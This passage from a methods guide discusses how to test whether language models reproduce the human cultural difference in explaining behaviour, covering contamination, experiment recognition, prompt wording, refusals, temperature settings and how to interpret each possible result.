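The analysis of the human data also needs terms for individual participants. AI models are not a random sample of any population, so it is better to report each one separately. Some may be the same model under different product names. In Didenko and colleagues' study, which listed 20 product names, the models under two of them gave identical answers to all 214 vignettes that both could answer.

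### Whether the model recognises the experiment

New vignettes are necessary because models are already familiar with the standard tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. The models almost always identified the trait or value that an item measured, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5 supplied the missing key word in 79 per cent of items, and when told to aim for a particular score, it came within about 0.1 points.

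Rewording an old vignette may not be enough. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), paraphrasing works for text a model has memorised word for word, but knowledge spread across many documents requires completely new material. Even with a new vignette, a model can still apply the published claim that Chinese people attribute behaviour to circumstances.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) offers a way to detect this. Bose ran five classic psychology experiments on language models, each in a labelled and a disguised form. The labelled prompts named the experiment, while the disguised ones presented the same task as routine work. Each form used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. For example, the invented version of a test of judging line lengths used strings of made-up symbols. Some prompts also included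 an agreeable or disagreeable persona. Bose released 41,904 answers, including those from two further experiments that did not work on models. The table gives the results without a persona for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI.

| Effect | Textbook, disguised | Textbook, labelled | Invented, disguised | Invented, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
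| Anchoring: how far an estimate followed a suggested number (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: extra preference for a safe option when the outcomes are described as gains | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue because of money already spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favouring one's own arbitrary group: refused the task | 14% | 24% | 19% | 10% |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, the model sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. Two Llama models hardly conformed even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also included an agreeable persona, the larger one conformed 46 per cent of the time on the textbook material but only 4 per cent on the invented material, as one would expect if it was recalling the famous experiment.

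Anchoring depended on whether the model could already answer the question, not on the label. The suggested number had no effect when it could, but the model adopted the number when the quantity was invented, which is reasonable if the number is the only information available. Framing had a stronger effect on the invented material, so the model can't only have been repeating a memorised result, though it may have learned the usual result of such experiments.

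Personas sometimes affected the answers more than the experimental conditions did. A disagreeable persona reversed the labelled framing effect, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the textbook material. In the experiment on whether people return favours, one of two that did not work, the agreeable persona always agreed to a request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not it had received a favour. Similarly, if a Chinese persona attributed every act to circumstances, adding a constraint could not change its answers, and the experiment would measure only the persona.

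Bose tested five effects, none of which concerns attribution, and tested all except conformity in only one model. Each kind of material used a single scenario, so the differences between textbook and invented material may not apply to other scenarios. Naming an experiment may also work as an instruction to produce its famous result, even if the model would never have recognised the experiment without the name.

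The design is still easy to adapt. Some prompts would introduce the pool story as part of a study of the fundamental attribution error in China and the United States, and the rest would present it as an ordinary question about a person. If the language difference appears only with the study label, the model is probably reproducing a result it has read about. Bose also suggests testing a false label, but did not run that check. If calling the task a study of memory changed the answers just as much, the cause would be the mention of an experiment, not knowledge of attribution research.

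A researcher can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what it knows about the original study. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the papers their experiments came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, but how close its guess was to the title was not significantly related to how well its answers matched people's. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim and asked for the effect size, treating an answer within 0.05 of the published d as a warning sign. Neither check can prove that prior knowledge did not affect a model's answers, because the model may know that East Asians are supposed to favour situational explanations without being able to name a paper or a number.

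### Wording, order, refusals and settings

A researcher should write two versions of each rating question, one the opposite of the other, and reverse the scale in half of the prompts. For Emma, the second version could ask how *unwilling* she is to help. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models in which ratings of statements and of their opposites tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. In people, the two ratings moved in opposite directions (−0.69 to −0.82). Reversing the scores on one version and then averaging the two removes most of the effect of this tendency to agree with both statements.

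The order of the options in multiple-choice questions should vary too. Didenko and colleagues kept it fixed, and where an automatic check could classify the options, the more secular or freedom-minded one came second 91.5 per cent of the time, so a model that tended to pick the second option would have seemed to hold those values. They also cite a comparison in which swapping the order of the options gave slightly better agreement than extra repeats at the same cost (62.5 against 60.9 per cent). Using two wordings and two scale directions for each prompt is a better use of four requests than sending the same request four times.

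Refusals and unreadable answers can distort a comparison when they are more common in one condition. In Bose's test of group favouritism, the model refused 24 per cent of the labelled textbook tasks with no persona but only about 2 per cent with either persona. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes it did not recognise. A report should therefore give the number of missing answers beside every average. A missing rating could have been anything from 1 to 7, so if 5 per cent are missing, the true average could lie within a range 0.3 points wide, which is larger than the whole language effect in the invented data.

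A temperature of 0 can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a model has a 55 per cent chance of giving a rating of 4 and a 45 per cent chance of giving 5 in English, and the reverse in Chinese. The average ratings differ by 0.1, but at a temperature of 0 the model would answer 4 in English and 5 in Chinese, a whole point apart. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which one model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs. A moderate temperature, with one run at 0 for comparison, is more informative.

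Reasoning before the answer may change how much a model corrects for the constraint. The amount of reasoning and its language should therefore stay the same in all conditions, and a second run should vary them. Lin also recommends recording the exact model version and the date, because companies update models without notice.

### What each result would allow a researcher to conclude

Before collecting data, a researcher should choose the smallest difference that would matter. A statistically non-significant result does not show that there is no difference, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Wu and Dreher set a margin of 0.20 scale points in advance. They gave each model two versions of the story, matched to two human samples whose ratings of the doctor's sense of duty differed by 0.34 points. The difference between the models' ratings of the two versions was reliably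 smaller than the margin, so Wu and Dreher could conclude that the versions had little effect. In the pool experiment, a reasonable margin would be half the human difference.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model's attribution index is higher than people's on the same items, for good and bad acts alike | The model leans more towards disposition than those people do. It may or may not be mistaken. |
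| Trait ratings under the constraint stay above the baseline, although the model estimates that nearly everyone would have acted the same way | The model neglects a known constraint. |
| Trait ratings stay above the baseline, and the model estimates that many people would have acted differently | The inference may be sound. The estimate needs checking against what people actually do. |
| The drop is larger in Chinese across many vignettes, wordings and checked translations | Prompt language changes how far the model allows for constraints. Without human data, nothing follows about whether it resembles people. |
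| The drop is larger in Chinese, and the gap between the languages reliably differs from the human gap by less than the margin | The model reproduces the human cultural difference on these vignettes. |
| The Chinese persona changes the answers, but the Chinese language does not | The model can answer as it expects a Chinese person to. Human data must show whether this is accurate or a stereotype. |
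| The answers change with the character's nationality, but not with language or persona | The model judges Chinese and American characters differently. This is not a Chinese or American way of explaining behaviour. |
| The language difference appears only when the prompt names the effect, or only with published vignettes | The model is probably reproducing a known finding. |
| The confidence interval for the language difference lies entirely within the margin around zero | Language has no effect large enough to matter on these vignettes. |
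| The interval includes both zero and the human difference | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more vignettes. |
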